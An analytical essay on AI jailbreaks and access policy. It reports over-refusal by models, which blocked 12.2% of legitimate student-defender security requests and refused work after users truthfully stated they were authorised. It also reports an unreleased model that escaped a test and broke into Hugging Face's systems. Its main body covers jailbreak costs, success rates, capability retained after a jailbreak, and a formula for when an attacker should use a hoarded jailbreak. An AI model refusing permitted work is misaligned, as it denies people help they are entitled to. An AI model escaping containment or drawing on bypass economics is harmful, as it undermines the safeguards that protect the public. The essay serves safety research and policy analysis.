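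**Security professionals** complain about lost work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude found a security flaw in the software engineer's own product, then stopped before finishing a one-line repair because of its safeguards. To apply for an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to wait days, submit an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. techtipsy points out that criminals use models that have no safeguards.

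Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, provide evidence that such cases aren't rare. They collected 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and unhelpful answers as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, but none about reading system logs. The models date from 2024, so these rates don't carry over to today's products. The basic problem remains, however, because defenders still have to talk about attacks to stop them.

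In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research arm, Talos, calls this friction a penalty on defenders alone. His main example comes from July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's usual hosted model refused to help investigate, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the switch delayed their response. Bianco concludes that security teams should keep a model that won't refuse them, at least as a fallback. He also thinks that attackers don't need jailbreaks, because they can choose a model with few restrictions.

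Some in the security industry have already switched to open models. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on refusals in security work, quotes Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat, who thinks the developers' policies push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense gives a different reason for running models locally. An unknown software flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and his colleagues don't want to send one to someone else's server.

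The security researcher Saxe (2026) makes the most complete argument for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe wants companies to make cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and wants American companies to release stronger open models too. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before they release it. Defenders also have more to gain, in Saxe's view, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means. Saxe adds that open models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer is watching them.

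The claim about defenders' advantages is plausible, but a lag of "a few months" offers limited reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's hardest cyber range, but GPT-6 Astra, which came only a few months later, did.

None of these professionals asks for more jailbreaks, and neither did the roughly 100 who signed an open letter in June against the US order that took Fable 5 off the market. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted the government to give defenders their best tools back. They were asking for the public model with its safeguards.

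**Advocates of openness** care more about who controls AI than about any particular refusal. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) draws on the Human Rights Foundation's work with dissidents. A company can read what an activist types into its chatbot, and a government can demand the records. Hosted models also usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which Gladstein thinks excludes billions of people. An open-weight model on the activist's own computer avoids both problems. Gladstein admits, however, that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the personal agents activists need. A jailbreak would solve neither problem, because the conversation still passes through the company's servers.

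Access Now, a digital rights organisation, takes the same side for a broader reason. Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026) presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI and a path to long-term independence. A commentary from the British policy institute Chatham House warns that closed approaches fail to account for the risk of centralised control over powerful technology. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* adds that public access and scrutiny have made earlier technologies safer. Some concentration already exists. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of US businesses' AI use through programming interfaces, though its author works for Reflection, an AI company with an interest in the debate.

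Together, these arguments make a decent case that current access is unfair, but a much weaker one that jailbreaks are the remedy. The developers' own rules support the claim of unfairness, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's most permissive tiers are mainly or entirely for organisations.

### Letting access follow identity

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025), a researcher at ETH Zurich, thinks there is no good answer to how strict filters should be, because few requests are clearly harmless or clearly harmful. For most, the harm depends on who is asking and why. The same question about how human antibodies recognise a virus could come from a student revising for an exam, who should get an answer, or from somebody who hopes to make a virus more dangerous, who should not.

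A safeguard that reads only the conversation can assess the context of a request only from what the user writes, and a malicious user can lie. This leaves the developer with what Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma. Wherever it sets the threshold for refusing requests, it will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones.

If honest users and attackers send the same mix of requests, any filter that reads only those requests must block both groups' requests at the same rate. If the mixes differ, the filter can block a larger share of the attackers' requests, but the gap between the two block rates can't exceed the difference between the mixes. A better classifier can get closer to that limit but can't pass it. For example, if the mixes overlap by 80%, the share of attackers' requests that the filter blocks can be at most 20 percentage points higher than the share of honest requests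 it blocks. To stop 95% of the attackers' requests, it would have to refuse at least 75% of the honest ones.

The actual overlap is unknown and surely varies between domains. Most users never work near the grey zone, so Fable can be strict about hacking without affecting the great majority of its sessions. The dilemma affects the minority who do work in that zone, and they are often the people with the most to gain from the model.

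Wybitul finds the same gap in each of the usual safeguards. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but then vaccine researchers lose it too. They can also train the model to judge whether a request is legitimate, or add separate filters that judge each answer. Both methods consider context, but they infer it from text that the user controls.

The results from the student competition fit this account well. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students truthfully said they were authorised or on the defending team, against 11.6% of other requests. The refusal rate reached 50% when these requests also contained words associated with attacks. The models had no way to check the students' statements, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such statements as a sign of deception, since attackers make them too.

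Wybitul proposes getting the context from a source that is harder to fake. The developer would sort the model's answers into risk categories and check whether the user has the credentials each category requires. Ordinary questions would need none. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity, a recognised institution would have to confirm that the user belongs to it, and an outside company experienced in identity checks would handle the verification. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. Wybitul also wants developers to publish the requirements, so that people can get credentials before they need them, and to tell users who are refused which credential they lack.

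Suppose that in the earlier example 60% of honest users have credentials and 5% of attackers have obtained them. A developer that admits only users with credentials would block 95% of attackers and 40% of honest users. A filter that reads only content would have to block at least 75% of honest users to stop as many attackers. But 40% is still a lot of people, including independent researchers, volunteers and others without an institution to vouch for them. An engineer like techtipsy, who already resents having to show a passport, would be no happier about also needing an employer's confirmation.

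Wybitul acknowledges these drawbacks, listing privacy, unequal access and friction from false alarms, and expects better verification and classifiers to reduce them. OpenAI and Anthropic now run schemes much like this one, and OpenAI gave similar reasons when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber. But people in the security industry told InternetUA that even after verification, models may answer a request in full one day and refuse it the next.

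Credential checks are also an incomplete response to jailbreaks. They stop people from using a false story to get past the safeguards, but a classifier still has to detect that an answer is about, say, advanced virology before the system can require credentials. A jailbreak that hides the topic would get around the check. Wybitul proposes a new technical design partly because separate classifiers can miss things. Verified identity makes the classifier's task easier, since it no longer has to assess anyone's intentions, but the classifier still has to withstand attack.

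### The facts on which the views depend

Much of the disagreement is about six questions of fact. The table shows the answer that each position needs.

| Question | Making jailbreaks expensive | Opening up access | Letting access follow identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a bypass cost, and who can pay? | Too little on some models today, but better safeguards would price most attackers out | Little enough for people without money or connections | Enough that few people can avoid the checks |
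| How much of the model's ability survives? | Most of it | Most of it, if jailbreaks are the remedy | Preferably little, so that vetted users keep their lead |
| What does a jailbreak add to open models? | A lot | Little for attackers | A lot |
| Whom do filters burden? | Mainly attackers, at a tolerable cost to others | Mainly honest users outside large institutions | Honest users and attackers alike, until the developer knows who is who |
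| How do authorities react to jailbreaks? | They make developers fix weak safeguards | They don't restrict everyone else's access | They let verified users carry on |
| Does vetting work? | Well enough to help honest users whom strict filters block | Badly, or mostly for large institutions | It admits honest people of all kinds and keeps attackers out |

Open models pose a problem for anyone who defends jailbreaks on grounds of fairness. If open models are nearly as good as hosted ones, safeguards on the hosted models achieve little, as Pliny and Bianco both argue, but so do jailbreaks, because an honest user could download an open model instead. Jailbreaks can make access fairer only if the hosted models are clearly better, and in that case jailbreaking them is also more useful to attackers. Saxe and Gladstein avoid this problem because neither relies on jailbreaks.

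An expensive jailbreak spreads access less widely than a cheap one because it mostly helps people who already have money, as in the earlier example of 1,000 actors. So if FAR.AI succeeds in making every model expensive to break, the remaining jailbreaks will be less dangerous overall, but access to them will be less equal.

How authorities react could matter more than either. If governments usually respond as the US did in June, when everyone lost Fable 5, one person's jailbreak can reduce access for millions, with well-connected organisations the first to regain it. The argument that jailbreaks make access more equal depends on that episode being an exception.

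Making jailbreaks difficult and checking users' identities work well together. Strict safeguards block more legitimate work, so they need a vetting system that can make exceptions, and vetting is pointless if people can easily bypass it. Anthropic and OpenAI already combine the two. Supporters of these measures disagree more sharply with those who want open access, over whether the hosted models' lead is worth protecting and whether vetting will ever reach freelancers and small hospitals.

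The facts alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, though. Someone who thinks that information should be free, or that nobody should have to show a passport to fix their own software, could accept FAR.AI's figures and still object to its conclusion. Pliny's wish to free the models for their own sake doesn't depend on any of the six answers.

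## What it costs to get past safeguards, and who can pay

All three views depend on what a jailbreak costs, and reported costs range from nothing to more than $14,000. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models. The rest arises because some researchers measure dollars, while others measure hours of expert time, the share of attempts that succeed, or signs of trouble in users' notes.

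### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's July leaderboard is the best source for dollar costs because its testers ran identical attacks on every model. The full technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), says they prepared 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 at random from known components, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

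The candidates then went through three rounds of testing in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The first round used eight harmful requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half of these were tested on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the new requests were tested on the full set of 72. The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to the full set.

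| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert had half as many tries, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5, about twelvefold, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 26-fold. The expert mostly exploited the same weak spots as random search, but more efficiently, and did best in the domains where random search had also done well. This kind of expertise did not help on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

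The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. A thousand failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so an attacker who kept searching might find a universal jailbreak soon after spending that much, or might never find one.

The dollar figures have several limitations, which don't all bias them in the same direction. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which a team of specialists built, so a beginner starting from scratch would pay more. However, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The testers also left out the more powerful and expensive kinds of attack. Their automated grader missed a third of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber, which suggests the success counts are too low. They checked whether a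 model complied, but not whether its answers were correct. Timm and colleagues treat the prices as a way to compare models for attackers who lack the toolkit, and the ranking seems much more reliable than any single price.

Prices also differ between domains. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone cost $24. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, however, the newer model did no better or did worse. Anyone who calls a model "hard to jailbreak" therefore needs to say in which domain.

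### Hours of expert time

AISI's testers measure how long a specialist needs to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold rise in that time between two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes because the tester could find and apply an already public jailbreak. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

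At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, seven hours of work costs $2,100, which a small company or a moderately successful fraudster could pay. The harder part is having the skill, or finding someone who has it and will use it for this purpose.

The 40-fold figure was for biological misuse, and safeguards in other areas can be much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

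Davies attributes the progress to companies' work on defences, not to smarter models. AISI's data support this. In a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. This fits FAR.AI's view that developers could fix weak safeguards by investing in them, and means a highly capable model can still be cheap to jailbreak.

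AISI's record is another reason not to treat the zeros in FAR.AI's table as proof of security. AISI's specialists broke every system they had tested, sometimes by inventing new techniques, while FAR.AI recombined known ones. Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, who have so far responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks.

### Results for the newest models

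Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them, but it reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds rather than what a jailbreak costs.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

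Attackers can try repeatedly, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once above these percentages. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in biology after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones give the developer more chances to notice. One success also gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would. Still, the figures suggest that a persistent person could get an isolated harmful answer even from a well-defended model.

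Gray Swan's public contest in late November shows how unevenly people succeed at getting past safeguards. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded at all, but they averaged 133 successes each. The totals don't show how many of the others lacked the skill and how many soon gave up. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against the weakest model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 0.3% of the time against the strongest, GPT-6.1 Terra.

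A jailbreak may cost nothing to find. In May, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak developed for the model's predecessor still worked without changes.

### Why novices reported so little trouble

A biology study seems to contradict the high prices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little biology experience access to several models and asked them difficult questions relevant to biological weapons. According to the abstract, 89.6% of these participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. If that were true of today's best-defended models, FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 would matter very little.

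The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the result in the body of the paper is that 89.6% of participants gave "no indication of difficulty" with safeguards. The evidence came mainly from free-text notes that participants wrote after each task. The suggested topics for those notes didn't include safeguards, though they did include cases where a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, so a serious obstacle would probably have come up fairly often. But someone who met two refusals, rephrased the question and forgot about it would count as having had no difficulty.

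There are also three differences between this study and the tests that produced high costs.

Participants mostly used older models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic introduced its classifiers for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but only 11% of participants used that model. The study therefore provides little evidence about the layered defences that FAR.AI failed to break a year later.

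**Many of the participants' requests were milder than FAR.AI's**, which were meant to be clearly about misuse. Much of the participants' work consisted of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which students and working biologists also ask. Participants may have had an easy time largely because such requests often didn't trigger safeguards. Some models did refuse to help with the study's most demanding exercise, a multi-step virology design task.

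If one model refused a question, participants could put it to another. If four models each refused 30% of a certain kind of question, independently of the others, all four would refuse less than 1% of the time. Refusals aren't really independent, so the true figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed the refusal rate of the most permissive model.

Some participants also had experience in prompting or evaluating models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

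Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of models in realistic situations. That is a fair criticism of the safeguards available in mid-2025, when a user could spread dual-use questions over several models. But the study doesn't show that a novice could get Fable 5 to answer a blocked question. Its findings are compatible with the leaderboard if safeguards are weak against questions that look ordinary and, on some models, strong against openly dangerous ones.

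### When it pays to wait

The prices above are for finding a jailbreak. Someone who has found one must then decide when to use it, because using it gives the developer a chance to notice and block it. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* proposes a simple model of that decision.

Two things change while an attacker waits. The jailbreak may stop working, because the developer improves its safeguards or somebody else finds and reports the same weakness. Meanwhile AI models become more capable, so a jailbreak that still works is worth more. The essay assumes that the chance of survival halves every h months and that each doubling of capability, which takes t months, adds the same amount of value. A jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting D months, compared with using the jailbreak immediately,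 is then

value = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more it is worth if it does. Waiting stops paying when the proportional gain from further progress, 1/(t + D) per month, has fallen to the rate at which the jailbreak decays, (ln 2)/h per month. Setting the two equal gives

best delay = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative.

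The essay sets t to 4.3 months, the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR. The results depend heavily on the half-life.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Less than a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
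| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The five-year row uses an estimate, cited in the essay, of how long unknown software flaws typically survive. It shows an extreme case of the formula, and seven years of steady AI progress is not a safe assumption for planning.

In the six-month row, the attacker's best wait is 4.4 months, but the expected gain is only 22%, with a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. An attacker who needs money soon might reasonably take it now. If the attacker values a gain 5% less for every month of delay, the best wait drops to about 1.7 months. A government agency with a budget and several jailbreaks in reserve can tolerate losing some of them, so it has much more reason to wait. In this model, then, money lets an attacker wait longer as well as pay for the search.

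The half-life is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Better reporting would shorten the half-life and make stockpiling less attractive. If the half-life is three months or less, there is practically no reason to wait. But a jailbreak that its owner keeps secret and never uses might last much longer than the ones researchers report. The jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had carried over from an earlier model even though it was public.

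The essay's assumptions are debatable, since the value of misuse might level off in some domains or rise much faster in others, for example when a model first becomes able to complete a whole attack unaided. As a compromise, an attacker can also use a jailbreak rarely and only on valuable targets. The basic incentive to wait would remain under most such changes, though, so the attacks that developers and researchers see come disproportionately from people who are impatient, careless or short of money. If nobody has been caught using a jailbreak on a particular model, the safeguards may be working or the people who can beat them may be waiting, and the essay's analysis can't show which.

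### Who appears in the records of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the actors were criminals after money or companies that sell spyware. Others were propaganda bodies run by states, groups that Anthropic suspects of working for governments, and individuals with political motives. Their projects ranged from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents.

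Press coverage of Claude's misuse includes state-linked, criminal and biology cases. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an operation connected to Iran that used Claude to help target US naval forces, and *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions cases tied to China, Russia and Yemen. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) describes criminals using the model to search more apps than would be practical by hand. The five biology cases involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), rather than the complete beginners who feature in many discussions of bioweapons.

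Less organised people misuse AI too. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone actors using models to plan shootings and bombings, and research on how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses frontier AI in combat and daily operations.

It is much less clear how many of these people needed a jailbreak. Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors continually test its safeguards and try to get around them, but its overview doesn't separate the cases that required a bypass from those in which Claude simply answered. Both probably occurred. AISI has found that some models answer certain malicious requests directly, even in a category the developer tries to block. Much of what Anthropic describes would also look ordinary in a conversation. Code for a fraudulent dating app may be hard to distinguish from code for a real one, and a propaganda institution can ask for articles without explaining what they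 are for.

Nearly all the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable appeared in only one, which concerned distillation. Strong safeguards may be keeping attackers away from the best models, or attackers may be holding back their best jailbreaks. But Fable had been on the market for less than three of the nine months, and attackers may need time to adopt a new tool. A simpler explanation is that the older models were good enough for what the attackers wanted to do.

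Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so the mix of actors doesn't show who misuses AI most often. The report would not include a teenager who got one harmful answer, or an intelligence agency that Anthropic failed to detect. The cases do show that misuse already extends well beyond the richest states, and that much of it doesn't require access to the most capable models.

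### Whose access grows at each price

A **cheap** jailbreak, which is free or costs up to a few hundred dollars to find, expands access for almost anyone who can pay for the computing time. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58, less than the $168 for a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's cyber test. Freelancers, students and dissidents benefit at this price, as do lone attackers, who have the fewest other ways to get expert help. They gain only the abilities of the model they jailbreak, so a jailbreak for Grok doesn't unlock Fable.

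When getting past safeguards takes a **middling** amount of money or work, up to a few thousand dollars or a day of an expert's time, skill matters more than money. Hobbyist jailbreakers, professional criminals and security specialists can get through, but most other people can't, even if they have the money. The risk of losing an account in their own name, and perhaps a job or contract that depends on it, also deters honest users. A fraudster with a disposable account has less to lose. Among equally skilled people, safeguards at this level therefore probably favour those who are already willing to break rules.

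A **high** price, above FAR.AI's $14,000, excludes most individuals, but a ransomware gang, a spyware vendor or a state could easily pay it. The time and specialists required, or the risk of detection, might still stop them, though states are best equipped to handle all three. States also tend to have other means of attack, so a jailbreak may add less to their abilities than to a lone beginner's. The result resembles the middle column of the 1,000-actor example.

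Sharing could change this pattern, since once one person has paid to find a jailbreak, others can use it for free. But Timm and colleagues expect developers to patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, so a shared one may not last long on a well-defended model. Anyone who has a valuable jailbreak therefore has good reason to keep it secret. Jailbreaks for the strongest models are likely to stay with the few who could afford to find them, though those for weakly defended models can spread freely because they are cheap to replace.

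## How much ability survives, and how much a user can draw on

A person who gets past a model's safeguards may not get the same model that a vetted user has. A jailbreak interferes with the request, and the answers can become less accurate as a result. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax and express it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy when jailbroken ÷ normal accuracy)

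If a model normally answers 80% of a set of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

The example of 1,000 actors assumed no tax, so a jailbreak gave its user all 100 points of capability, compared with 40 for the public version. With a 25% tax, the user would get 75 points. With a tax above 60%, the user would get fewer than 40 points and do better with the public version. Researchers have measured taxes both above and below 60%.

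### Large losses in 2025

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues introduced the measure in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Judging whether a dangerous answer is good takes an expert, so they used harmless questions and made models treat them as forbidden. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's safety training and reworded school maths problems so that the characters were, for example, counting bombs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. They left out any question a model still refused, so the tax reflects only the quality of the answers.

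One jailbreak reduced accuracy on school maths by 91%, while others barely reduced it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were.

The wrong answers could look convincing. The correct answer to one problem was 20 kilograms, but a jailbroken model explained its working in detail and arrived at 7. A user who needed the model's help might not notice the error, although someone who could have solved the problem alone probably would.

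Most jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much on the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, as on the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion. If this had remained true of later models, developers could have counted on many jailbreakers getting a badly weakened model.

### Smaller losses on newer models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Anthropic's own models. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The average tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when Opus could think for as long as it needed. In the 1,000-actor example, this drop would raise a jailbreaker from 67 points to 92.

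| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal and jailbroken accuracy | Tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking: normal and jailbroken accuracy | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of hazardous biology | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
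| Planning how to assemble DNA | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

Nearly two-thirds of the remaining tax on Opus 4.6 comes from the last test. Without that test, the average tax would be about 3.5%. On all five tests, including that one, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Someone who jailbreaks the strongest model can therefore get more from it than someone with unrestricted access gets from a model a step or two below.

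Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes many that an attacker couldn't use. But the strongest one got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests through on the three models that had these classifiers. With that jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. The variants that were best at evading the classifiers didn't reduce ability any more than the rest did. A few other jailbreaks also got through fairly often, but they reduced the model's ability by a tenth to a third.

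The models in this study are older than Fable 5, for which FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak. If someone does find one, the low tax gives little reason to expect its answers to be much worse than normal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. Anthropic was testing its own models, but it had no obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, which makes the result easier to trust. The study still covers only one family of models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones.

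### Why the two studies differ

The two studies probably got different results mainly because they tested different models. Every model in the 2025 study came out before Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, and Haiku 4.5 still lost a third of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often lost track of the question before they could reason about it. A somewhat larger model may do no better until it can keep track of the question, so both studies could be right about the models they tested.

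The studies also used different jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues mostly used published academic attacks, while most of those in the newer study came from experienced testers who had attacked real products. In the 2025 study, the attacks that changed the user's instructions most tended to reduce performance most, and even a better model can't recover information that an attack has removed from those instructions.

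To get better answers, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each combination of jailbreak and test, and kept the best result. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using only one would have understated the jailbroken models' accuracy by several percentage points on most jailbreaks. The published figures therefore apply to an attacker who experiments and can tell which answers are better.

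### Reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks interfere more with reasoning than with recall. Averaged over the Claude models, the tax was 12.0% on the test of biology knowledge and 21.8% on graduate-level science. The science test relies more on reasoning. Without a jailbreak, thinking before answering improved accuracy on it by 25 percentage points, compared with only about 1 point on the biology test. Zhu and colleagues suggest that coping with the jailbreak uses some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then carry over into later steps. They didn't test this explanation, and five tests are too few to establish the pattern firmly. Nikolić and colleagues found no link between the tax and the difficulty of a maths problem, but even easy maths problems take some reasoning.

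If errors carry over from one step to the next, a small loss of accuracy on single questions could become a large one on long tasks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a model's chance of completing each step from 99% to 97%, a loss of about 2%. The chance of finishing a task with 20 steps that must all succeed then falls from 82% to 54%, a loss of about a third. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would lose less.

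Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. They gave open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Across nine jailbreaks, the average loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question sets. Losses ranged from less than 2% to about 76%. Even the jailbreak that had done best on single questions was much more damaging here, though Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a part of it that they hadn't adapted to the new setting.

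The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The agent followed some of the jailbreaks' instructions only part of the time, leaving between a quarter and three-quarters of its work where a developer's monitoring would have flagged it. Following them throughout might have lowered its score further. But the researchers only made simple changes to jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might find one that lowers the score less. Nikolić and colleagues mention an earlier test of jailbroken agents, AgentHarm, that found little loss of ability, though it used only one jailbreak.

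The tax matters most for the spread of access on long tasks, because the most valuable uses of frontier models increasingly involve hours or days of independent work. With a 40% tax, a jailbreaker in the earlier example would have 60 points, well above the public version's 40 but well below the vetted users' 100.

### What novices got out of the models

All of these measurements describe what a model can do, but a person also has to ask for the right thing and recognise a good answer. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study of novices reported little trouble with safeguards, so the study gives an idea of how much ability is lost when users struggle with those two tasks.

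Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. Most did one task each, either with AI or with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

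People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it, according to the abstract. This number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large improvement, but the novices still got most of the questions wrong.

Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The two groups scored about the same on the eighth, a long virology exercise for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four sets with expert results, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate their ability.

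Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. On a test of practical biology research, the scores were 42% and 61%. By the jailbreak tax formula, these users lost 49% and 30% of the model's ability, several times the average tax on Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different, but it suggests that a beginner's lack of skill can reduce the ability they get from a model far more than a good jailbreak does.

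Novices with AI clearly beat the best model on only one written test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%. Even that result is doubtful because a few participants had found questions from the test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

Part of the problem was knowing when to trust the models. Most participants tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Even when participants with AI said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

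The study was small (the written tests relied mainly on the group of ten), participants knew whether they were using AI, and all the work was done at a computer. On an exam question, a novice needs hardly any skill to benefit from a better model, because accepting its answer is enough. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the instructions.

### The same question in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge to carry out experiments successfully. This uncertainty led to a laboratory trial.

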